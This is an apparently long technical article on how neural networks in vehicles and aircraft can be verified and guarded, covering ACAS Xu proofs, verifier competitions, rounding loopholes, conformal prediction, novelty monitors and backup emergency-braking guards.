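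The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the first neuron into its two cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = 0. If *x* is at most 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the property. But each additional neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so *n* neurons can give 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

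A verifier can often avoid most of the splitting by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. For *x* between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1 without splitting. The lines are still loose in places, since the first allows *h*₁ to be 0.5 at *x* = 0, where it is actually 0. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer, so the best verifiers combine lines with splitting.

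Verifiers are also good at refuting claims. Katz and colleagues say this network's output always equals its input, but their equations make it the absolute value of *x*. A verifier given this claim would return a counterexample such as *x* = −1, for which *y* = 1.

### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. The system picks a network based on its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

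Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such testing cannot rule out faults between the tested points, so they wrote a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties.

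| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
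| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice in a region | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

Across 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out in five. The runs took about ten days of computing time in total, far less than the worst case, because Reluplex first tried to repair a neuron with inconsistent values and split it only after five attempts. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined all the others.

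The counterexamples were at least as informative as the proofs. One was an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a fault that engineers had also seen in simulation and planned to remove by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to the second property showed that the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant that the property was mistaken.

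Katz and colleagues also tested how far five arbitrary inputs to one network could each change without changing the network's advice. For the first input, they proved that the advice stays the same when each of its values changes by up to 0.025 (on the network's own scale), and they found a counterexample at 0.05. A single check took between one second and four hours.

ACAS Xu suited this work unusually well. Every input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a few inequalities, and the network's output can be compared with the right answer in the lookup table.

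### What current verifiers can do

Research teams have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The results for 2025 are in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

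The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 percent. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, so work that had taken ten days in 2017 now took six hours at most. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement, but Reluplex had also left some of the problems unsolved.

The 95 percent is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concerned two very small networks that classify sentences. The shares for image networks vary much more. (The last two rows come from a second track of the competition.)

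| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
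| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for networks a thousand times smaller. The difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many neurons could be either active or inactive over the input set. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons fixed in one state. The designers of the other three image sets had also removed the problems that a simple method could solve, so the tools would probably do better on a random selection.

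A verification problem counts as solved when a tool either proves that the network has the required property or finds a counterexample. One set of problems tested whether small changes in brightness could alter the answers of networks that recognise German traffic signs. The winner solved 43 of the 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples.

Verifiers can have bugs too. In another set of 50 problems, the designers had hidden a counterexample in every network, so "proved" was always the wrong answer. NeuralSAT and CORA, the tools in second and fourth place, reported 12 and 18 proofs and received points for them. Most verifiers return only a verdict, which nobody can check without repeating the work. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs that can be checked separately as a longer-term goal for the competition. An assessor who relies on a verifier should ask for such proofs, or at least for agreement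 between two tools built on different methods.

### Pedestrians in pixels

Kaulen and colleagues include one benchmark that resembles the pedestrian detector, a simplified version of the object detector YOLO. The property to be checked is that the detector still finds an object after any small change to the pixels, and α,β-CROWN solved 85 percent of the 72 problems. But the designers had replaced most of the network with a much smaller one, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels. If a camera with a 50-degree field of view had that resolution, each pixel would cover about one degree, and a person half a metre wide standing 50 metres away would be narrower than one pixel. The National Academies judge verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the best current perception models.

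Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but not with specifying the property to prove. An engineer would like to prove that the detector reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but there is still no formal rule for identifying those images. If there were, the car could use that rule instead of the network. As Bensalem and colleagues note, it is fairly easy to specify an error rate for a detector. But an error rate is defined by the images that cameras capture on real roads and the correct answer for each, and a verifier has neither.

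Researchers therefore start from an image whose correct answer they know and prove that the network still gives that answer after small changes. The vision transformers in the table work on images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and each of the 3,072 values may rise or fall by one step. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits and far too many for any testing programme to cover, though to a person they all look like the same photograph. The proof no longer applies if a woman in a dark coat in front of a white wall moves by one pixel, because some values at the edge of her coat then change by perhaps 200 steps.

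Proofs about movement have the same problem of scale. One benchmark in the 2025 competition tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves or turns slightly. The tools solved nearly all of its problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 46 centimetres between one image and the next.

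The National Academies suggest covering larger changes, such as a change in the weather, by training another network, a generator, to produce images from a few numbers. The verifier then treats the generator and the perception network as a single network. In one benchmark of this kind, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the view from the car behind. The property to check is that the perception network estimates nearly the same distance from that image. Three tools solved all 21 problems, proving the property in nine and finding counterexamples in 12.

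This reduces thousands of pixel values to five inputs, one of which has a physical meaning. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on images without road workers will probably not produce one that shows them. The counterexamples are also ambiguous, because the second network may have estimated the distance incorrectly or the generator may have placed the vehicle in the wrong position.

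Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a pedestrian by comparing two outputs. For example, "wherever the old detector reports a pedestrian, the new one does too" is a precise property that would be very useful after an update. Until recently, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve several networks, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that can. Proving such a property for every possible image is still far out of reach, because the verifier has to handle two networks at once and cover more than the images close to one photograph. In 2017, Katz and colleagues managed comparisons over all inputs only for small networks.

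### From the network to the vehicle

Even for ACAS Xu, nobody had proved that two aircraft would not collide. The proofs concern the advice that a network gives in one situation. Whether following that advice keeps the aircraft apart depends on how quickly they turn, what the intruder does and what the networks advise a few seconds later. Katz and colleagues leave this question for future work.

Closed-loop verification analyses a controller together with equations for how the vehicle moves. The verifier tracks the whole set of possible states from one moment to the next. Errors in the bounds can grow at every step, because each step starts from the loose bounds of the previous one. *ARCH26* describes a 2026 closed-loop verification competition in which teams applied four tools to 12 benchmarks.

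One closed-loop proof in VNN-COMP 2025 concerns a small four-rotor drone controlled by a neural network. To avoid following the drone step by step, its designers trained a second network to compute a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero when the drone is at its target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If *V* always decreases while it is below some limit *c*, a drone that starts with *V* below *c* can never leave that region and must settle at its target. The benchmark divides the task into rings, each containing the states for which *V* lies between two values. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 68 of the 80 rings and found counterexamples for the other 12.

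Such a proof covers every state in a ring, and it concerns what the drone does as well as what its controller outputs. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The drone moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its position, tilt and speeds.
- A small network, trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion, stands in for the equations themselves.
- The controller receives the six numbers directly and does not have to work them out from a camera image.

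The second assumption is the easiest to overlook. If the imitation is slightly wrong, or a gust of wind or a worn propeller changes how the drone moves, *V* may rise where engineers proved it would fall. They can measure the imitation's error and repeat the proof with a margin for it, but this usually shrinks the region they can prove safe.

To include a camera, engineers again need a model of what it sees. Another benchmark includes such a model for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces the image that the controller steers by. The tools proved 59 of 60 properties, each stating that the controller stays close to a linear rule within a small region. Engineers can use these linear rules in a closed-loop analysis, but that analysis depends on how realistic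 the generated images are.

For the emergency brake, engineers could leave the camera out of the proof and assume a limit on the detector's error instead. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian standing in the road, and the controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 18 metres. If the reported distance is wrong by at most one metre, the pedestrian is at least 17 metres away at that moment. The car travels 2.8 metres during the 0.2 seconds the brakes take to respond, then needs 14 metres to stop on a dry road. It therefore stops within 16.8 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

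This is a valid proof, and a verifier could extend it to every speed and every level of grip. The proof's only assumption about the detector is that it reports the pedestrian by the time she is 18 metres away and measures her distance to within a metre. No verifier can prove this assumption, but engineers can test it by counting how often the detector meets it. A detector that loses her at 40 metres still meets the requirement if it finds her again at 25 metres, but not if it finds her only at 15.

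### Proofs and rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but the chip that runs it in a car, for example, rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), shows that a proof about the exact network need not hold for the network running on the chip.

Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden switch that changes the network's answers depending on how the computer rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, and a computer working in double precision gets this right. In single precision, the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so it drops the 1 and gets 0. A network can use the result of such a sum to change its answers. Other switches respond to the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A verifier would then certify the network's harmless behaviour, while a car using the network could run the harmful version.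 This worked against every verifier they tested. Making the verifier's calculations more precise would not help, because the car's computer would still round.

These networks are deliberate sabotage, which matters to a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier but says little about honest mistakes. There is other evidence that rounding matters without an attacker. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. On the networks for 100 classes of photograph, the tool NNV had 190 proofs and no errors under the strict rule,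 but 19 of the 190 counted as wrong under the other. (NNV can also use a statistical method that gives only probable answers, which may explain some of these.)

For 2026, the organisers standardised the software that checks counterexamples and stopped using borderline counterexamples to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts repeatable but does not establish which are correct, since the verdict on a case close enough to the boundary can change with the hardware.

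Rounding is still the easiest of the three gaps to close. Developers can fix the order of operations on the chip and prove the property for that order. They can also run the network on whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as none grows too large for the chip to store. Szász and colleagues mention a related approach, fixed-point arithmetic, as a way to get proofs that hold in practice. Quantised networks already use 8-bit whole numbers, so developers would mainly need to verify the quantised version instead of the original.

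### Proofs as a condition for deployment

Some researchers want a regulator or an automatic gatekeeper to let an AI system operate only if there is a proof that it is safe. ARIA's programme originally had this aim. The main argument is that the failures that matter are too rare for testing to find. Katz and colleagues similarly argue that ruling out erroneous alerts is paramount for certifying a system like ACAS Xu.

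Others think the verifier is the smaller part of the problem. Bensalem and colleagues hold that existing methods cannot provide guarantees for whole systems with learned components. They would first use verifiers and tests to find and repair faults, then establish statistical bounds for the whole system. The National Academies consider proofs about small pixel changes useful against malicious attacks, but think that changes in conditions such as the weather matter more in most applications.

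The evidence from perception mostly supports the second group. In the competition, problems about aircraft advice, where the inputs were distances and angles, were easy to state and solve with the tools. For images, the tools proved properties far weaker than pedestrian safety requires. Ten years of improvements in verifier speed would let those proofs run with less computation and on larger networks, but would not produce a definition of a pedestrian.

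Requiring robustness proofs for detectors could even do harm, because regulators might end up approving the ones that miss more people. Developers can make a network easier to verify by keeping it small and training it to ignore small changes in its input, but this often makes it less accurate. The two vision transformers in the 2025 competition are only about 60 percent accurate at sorting ordinary photographs into ten classes, while unrestricted networks get well over 90 percent. These two are research examples, though, and much smaller than a product would be.

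The first group has a much better case for components with few inputs and a clear purpose. A learned controller that decides how hard to brake from a distance, a speed and an estimate of the road's grip is more like ACAS Xu than a detector. Engineers can write down what it must do, and current tools can check a network of that size in minutes. An assessor could reasonably refuse to approve such a controller without a proof that covers the version on the chip and lists its assumptions about the brakes, the road and the detector.

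## Whether a system can detect its own model's errors

Nobody can prove that a car's pedestrian detector will report every pedestrian in time, but the car might be able to detect when the detector is likely to fail. It could then slow down or hand control to a simpler system. The engineer would need to know only how reliable the warnings of likely failure are, not which pedestrians the detector will miss.

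If a detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and the car gets a warning for nine in ten of those misses, the detector misses only one pedestrian in 1,000 without warning. But a miss can produce the same output as an empty road, because the detector gives confidence scores only for the people it reports. The warning therefore has to come from weak scores that the detector would normally discard, from earlier images or from another sensor.

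### Making confidence match the error rate

A detector gives each region of an image a score for "pedestrian" and converts that score into a number between 0 and 1. Training does not ensure that this number is a true probability. To check, an engineer can collect the regions that received a number near 0.9 and count how many contain a pedestrian. If only seven in ten do, the detector is overconfident.

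The National Academies describe two standard corrections. Platt scaling feeds the detector's probability into a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers, which the engineer fits to labelled examples. Temperature scaling does a similar job when there are several labels. It divides all the network's raw scores *z* by one number *T* before converting them into probabilities:

*pₖ* = e^(*zₖ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

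If "pedestrian" scores 4 and "no pedestrian" scores 0, the network's probability for a pedestrian is 98 percent at temperature *T* = 1 and 88 percent at *T* = 2. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes, but its confidence is closer to how often it is correct.

Because these methods fit only one or two numbers, they need little data. A car can update the numbers while driving if the correct answer soon becomes available. For example, it can compare a pedestrian's predicted path with the path she took over the next few seconds, but it cannot do this for a pedestrian it never detected.

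Calibration alone does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A detector that is right 98 percent of the time and always outputs 98 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless as a warning because it does not drop when the detector is wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose an engineer wants the car to know how far away a pedestrian is, and will accept an error in 1 percent of cases. She proceeds as follows:

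1. She collects 999 cases that played no part in training and measures the true distance in each.
2. For each case, she calculates a score, here the difference between the reported distance and the true one.
3. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 990th as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.
4. On the road, the car adds the threshold to each reported distance and subtracts it, and treats everything in between as possible.

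If the 990th score is 0.8 metres and the detector reports a pedestrian at 20 metres, the car uses a range of 19.2 to 20.8 metres for her distance.

The method also works for labels. The score is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, and the set includes every label that scores no higher than the threshold. The National Academies show 99 percent prediction sets for three photographs of a fox squirrel, and all three sets include the right label. A car can slow down when its detector's prediction set includes both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", because either label could be right.

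The guarantee depends on how the new case's score ranks among 1,000 scores, its own and those of the 999 old cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case the interval includes the true distance. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so a poor detector gets wider intervals but the same 99 percent guarantee.

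The 99 percent is an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the engineer might have collected. With the set she has, the actual error rate will probably be between 0.5 and 1.7 percent. To allow only one error in 33,000, as in the earlier example of an emergency brake, she needs at least 32,999 cases. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score in the set, so a single mislabelled image could make every interval uselessly wide.

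Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but driving often violates it. Thirty images of the same pedestrian are not thirty separate cases, and cases collected in summer are not exchangeable with cases from winter. The method itself gives the engineer no warning when the guarantee no longer holds. The National Academies therefore stress that calibration data should be as close as possible to what the system will encounter in use.

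### Why the guarantee covers only the average

Even when the assumption holds, the errors may all occur in one kind of case. Suppose 5 percent of encounters with pedestrians are at night, and the intervals include the true distance in 80 percent of night encounters and 100 percent of day encounters. The average is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 100 = 99 percent, which is the guaranteed rate, but the intervals are wrong for one pedestrian in five at night. For a driver with 30 percent of her encounters at night, they are wrong 6 percent of the time.

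The engineer can fix this problem by collecting 999 night cases and giving them their own threshold. The same fix works for any group that she can name and the car can recognise, but covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions would take about a billion labelled cases. She also has to think of each group first. The SMIRK team, for example, did not single out road workers.

Ideally, the intervals would be right 99 percent of the time in every individual scene. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, unless its intervals have infinite expected length. (The result applies when conditions vary continuously, as they do on a road.)

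The reason is that exactly the same scene practically never occurs twice. Two worlds could be identical except in one scene, where the detector is wrong by one metre in the first and by 50 metres in the second. The 999 calibration cases almost certainly don't include that scene, so they would be the same in both worlds. A method that has to be right in both must therefore allow for an error of 50 metres, and the same argument applies to any other distance. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that later work found similar difficulties even for less demanding goals.

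An engineer can get around the theorem by assuming that similar scenes produce similar errors. She can then estimate the error in one scene from the errors in similar scenes, and her estimates improve as she collects more data. The assumption is reasonable when a scene consists of a distance and a speed. It is much less safe for images, because a change too small to see can alter a network's output and nobody knows which differences between streets affect the detector.

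### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

These guarantees lapse in unfamiliar conditions, so a car also needs to detect such conditions. A novelty detector usually compares the network's internal representation of a new input with its representations of the training data, and raises an alarm if they are far apart.

An alarm that relies on the network's own representation of an input fails when the network has not learned to represent how that input differs from its training data. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features its training task requires. Suppose the training images contain no posters and never vary in flatness, and the detector represents each figure only by its height, its width and the position of its legs. A life-size pedestrian on an advertising poster could match a real one in all three. The two would then have the same representation, so no alarm threshold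 could separate them.

Developers respond by training on images that are as varied as possible, which helps but does not guarantee success. The National Academies point out that collecting novel examples is paradoxical, because a developer who has them will usually want to train the main network on them, and then they are no longer novel. The developer can instead choose properties that are likely to vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and collect or generate examples across the range of each.

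There is also a mathematical limit. Let *P* be the distribution of familiar inputs, *Q* the distribution of one kind of novel input, and *A* the set of inputs that raise an alarm. Then for any novelty detector,

*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) ≤ 1 − overlap(*P*, *Q*),

where the overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If they overlap by 40 percent and the developer accepts false alarms on 1 percent of familiar inputs, no detector can recognise more than 61 percent of the novel ones.

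Learning makes this harder, because the developer has examples from *P* but none from *Q*. For any detector she builds, *Q* could produce only inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, and the detector would miss all of them. Collecting more images from *P* does not help. As with conformal prediction for individual scenes, any guarantee depends on an assumption about cases that nobody has seen.

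The National Academies ask how much it would help to train on massive collections of unrelated images. Two recent tests suggest that it helps a lot, but not for every category of image. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose vision models trained on very large image collections. Both detected novel images far better than methods built on networks trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 did better than CLIP when the novel categories closely resembled familiar ones, but still performed poorly on some categories.

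The other test, *ICONIC-444* (2026), used a collection of 3.1 million industrial images. It tried three CLIP-based novelty detectors on a task involving almonds, chosen for its simplicity, and CLIP underperformed both at classifying the familiar images and at recognising the novel ones. Such detectors would probably do better in a car, because street scenes are much more common than sorted almonds in general image collections, but they might not if the car used an infrared camera.

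### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs is useful only if the network tends to be wrong about them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they discard. They warn that very good scores for recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

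Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with a small experiment in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They trained a classifier that was 79 percent accurate on ordinary small photographs, then added copies with altered brightness. They built one monitor from the classifier's own features and another from the features of an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The percentages below are derived from their published results.

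| Monitor built from | Classifier errors that raised an alarm | Correct answers that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own features | 23% | 23% |
| The autoencoder's features | 57% | 45% |

A monitor that raised alarms for 23 percent of the images at random would have done as well as the one built from the classifier's features. The autoencoder monitor was only somewhat better than chance at finding errors, although it was much better than the feature-based monitor at recognising altered brightness. Both monitors were simple demonstrations, so the table shows how misleading a novelty score can be but does not measure how well the best monitors work.

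### A monitor for an emergency brake

Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor on an emergency brake in the CARLA driving simulator. A car drove along a city street until a pedestrian suddenly stepped out between parked cars. The car stopped if its detector, a version of YOLO, found a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast, as in fog, or if the detections changed implausibly from one image to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, disturbing the images with smoke, sun flare, rain, missing pixels and other faults.

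The monitor looked good when judged on individual images, but much worse when judged by its effect on the car. It raised an alarm for about three-quarters of the images in which the detector made an error, and gave false alarms for only 6.5 percent of all images. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in about eight runs, or 15 percent. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced the car's driving time by 80 percent.

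The two results are compatible because a single false alarm ended the run. If false alarms occurred at random in 6.5 percent of images, the first would come after about 15 images on average, in a run of 220. The false alarms probably came in clusters, which would explain why the car did not lose more driving time. With a better monitor the car would lose less, and a real car could slow down briefly instead of stopping for good. But even a much lower false alarm rate per image can be too high for a car that processes thirty images a second.

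Safety depends on how a system responds to an alarm as well as on the alarm itself. In this experiment the car stopped in response to an alarm, whereas in SMIRK an alarm from the anomaly detector can prevent braking. The anomaly detector examines only what the pedestrian detector has already found, so it cannot reveal a missed pedestrian. Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects within ten metres because its results on close-up images were highly unreliable, so it does not help when someone steps out just in front of the car.

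Monitors also share computing time with the detector. A monitor that takes longer over each image may be more accurate, but it leaves the detector less time. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, adjusted both together and reduced the modelled risk of a camera-based emergency brake by 42.3 percent without extra hardware. An engineer who buys the two components separately may miss this gain.

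### A simple controller in reserve

A different approach is to accept that the learned component will make errors and limit their effects. In this design, often called a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple one, which engineers have verified by conventional means, can take over. A switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from its current state, and hands over control before that becomes impossible.

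Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 metres a second, and the backup controller takes half a second to respond and then slows it by 4 metres per second squared. At top speed, the drone travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down and another 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres before it stops. If the switch checks the drone's position ten times a second, the drone can travel another 2 metres between checks. A switch that hands control to the backup when a check finds the drone within 62 metres of the boundary will keep it inside, whatever the learned controller does.

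The proof covers only the navigation system, the switch and the backup controller, all of which can be conventional. It holds even if the learned controller is untested or malicious. The drawback is that the learned controller can't use the outer 62 metres of the airspace when flying towards the boundary at full speed.

The drone's navigation system can locate the boundary without machine learning, but a car has to detect the pedestrian before any switch can calculate whether there is still room to stop.

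### Two ways to justify trust

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two perspectives on this problem. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself, through careful training, testing, internal restrictions and automated examination. From the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers trust the component as little as possible and rely on layers of guards, the last of which they understand almost completely.

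Most real designs fall between the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the learned component. The dependability perspective resembles the way engineers have long used bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise supporters of the trustworthiness perspective for often failing to assess realistically what harm a failure could do and how much confidence is needed. For cars, however, they accept that engineers need both perspectives.

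They compare several arrangements by asking where each guard gets its picture of the road.

| Arrangement | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control without a guard | Not assured |
| A guard that checks planned actions against the main system's picture of the road | Not assurable, because a pedestrian missing from the picture is missing for the guard too |
| A guard with its own learned perception | Not assurable, though the second picture may help |
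| Several different learned perception systems that build one picture, with a guard on actions | Weakly assured |
| Any of these with a conventional backup that has its own simple sensing | Assured, if the backup covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |

The learned layers are still useful above a conventional backup. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this arrangement with a nuclear power station, where a limiting system keeps the plant within safe bounds so that the emergency shutdown is rarely needed. In a car, the main system might recognise an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer that also treats the box as an obstruction could change lanes early, so the backup would not need to intervene.

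How much a middle layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same scenes as the main system. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that nobody can validate that the failures are fully independent, and the same problem limits the benefit of a vote between sensors. They do suggest one promising check for the car's picture of the road. The perception system predicts what its sensors should register next, and a large mismatch triggers a slower, more careful analysis. If a vehicle the system has been tracking disappears, the analysis might produce the explanation that another, undetected vehicle is hiding it. This kind of check could reveal that a detector has lost a pedestrian it was tracking, but it could not reveal a pedestrian the detector never found.

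The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the conventional backup, which in a car covers only a small part of the danger because forward collisions are one hazard among many. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which existing emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. As one remedy, they propose a set of backups, each specialised for one kind of driving, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic. Another component, which also needs assurance, would choose between them.

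### A guard that does not recognise pedestrians

A guard can brake for any solid object in the car's path, so it may not need to identify the object as a pedestrian. A lidar can find such objects without machine learning. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of this kind designed for an experimental vehicle in Munich. The guard has its own lidar, runs on cheap hardware and follows fixed rules.

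The guard uses the main software's planned path to work out the strip of road the car's body will sweep over. It ignores lidar points outside this strip and groups the rest into objects. When an object first enters the strip, the guard can brake simply because the object is in the way. After three scans, or about a third of a second, the guard relies on an estimate of the object's motion and brakes only if a collision looks imminent in two or three scans in a row.

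Pan and colleagues simulated 200,000 encounters in which a target the size of a pedestrian crossed in front of a car travelling at 3 to 30 kilometres an hour. Prompt braking could have prevented a collision in 34,663 of them, and the guard triggered braking in 26,276 of these (75.8 percent). It also triggered braking in 799 of the 71,497 encounters in which no collision would have happened (1.12 percent). When a vehicle ahead braked, the guard missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions.

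Even the 75.8 percent probably overstates the share of accidents prevented, because it counts orders to brake. On average, the order came 0.35 seconds before the expected collision. The simulated brakes needed 0.2 seconds to respond and about 0.15 seconds more to reach full force, so in a typical case they would have reached it at around the moment of impact. The simulation also gave the guard the target's position and speed with some random error added, so it tested the braking rules but not whether a lidar would have found the target.

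Pan and colleagues accept the misses because they designed the guard as a last resort and expect the main software to deal with any pedestrian it can detect in time. That is reasonable for a second layer, but it means the guard cannot make up for a detector that regularly misses people in dark clothing, since the guard would still order no braking in about a quarter of the avoidable collisions.

*Dual Stress* (2026) reports a much better result for another simulated monitor. When the experimenters reran 85 collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided 82 of them. But it is unclear how much the alarm contributed, because stopping a car early prevents many collisions whatever the reason, and the experimenters had not yet tested equally hard braking at moments without an alarm.

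### What false alarms cost

Even a false alarm rate of 1.12 percent can make most emergency stops needless, because harmless encounters are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose a car in a city passes 20 pedestrians a day who cross near its path without being in danger, and that these encounters resemble the simulated ones. The guard would brake hard for no reason about once every four or five days. If the driver needs the emergency brake once in five years, there would be about 400 needless emergency stops for each necessary one. She might well switch the guard off long before she needed it.

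Needless stops can also cause injuries. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which examined SMIRK during its development, notes that wrongly triggered emergency braking might lead to a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby add that if a guard brakes too readily, the main system may have to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre that the guard would interrupt.

An aircraft may not be able to stop. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. The monitor rejects landing sites that seem to include a road or a building, and if it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor appeared to remove about 80 percent of the hazard when judged on individual sites, but only about a third when judged on where the drone ended up landing, because rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with a worse one.

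An engineer can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the guard acts, as Pan and colleagues did, but the guard then acts later and misses more people. Only better sensing reduces both false alarms and missed people. For a given sensor, the engineer has to decide how many needless stops to accept to prevent one collision. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* is among the works that now report both how much a monitor improves safety and how much it reduces availability.

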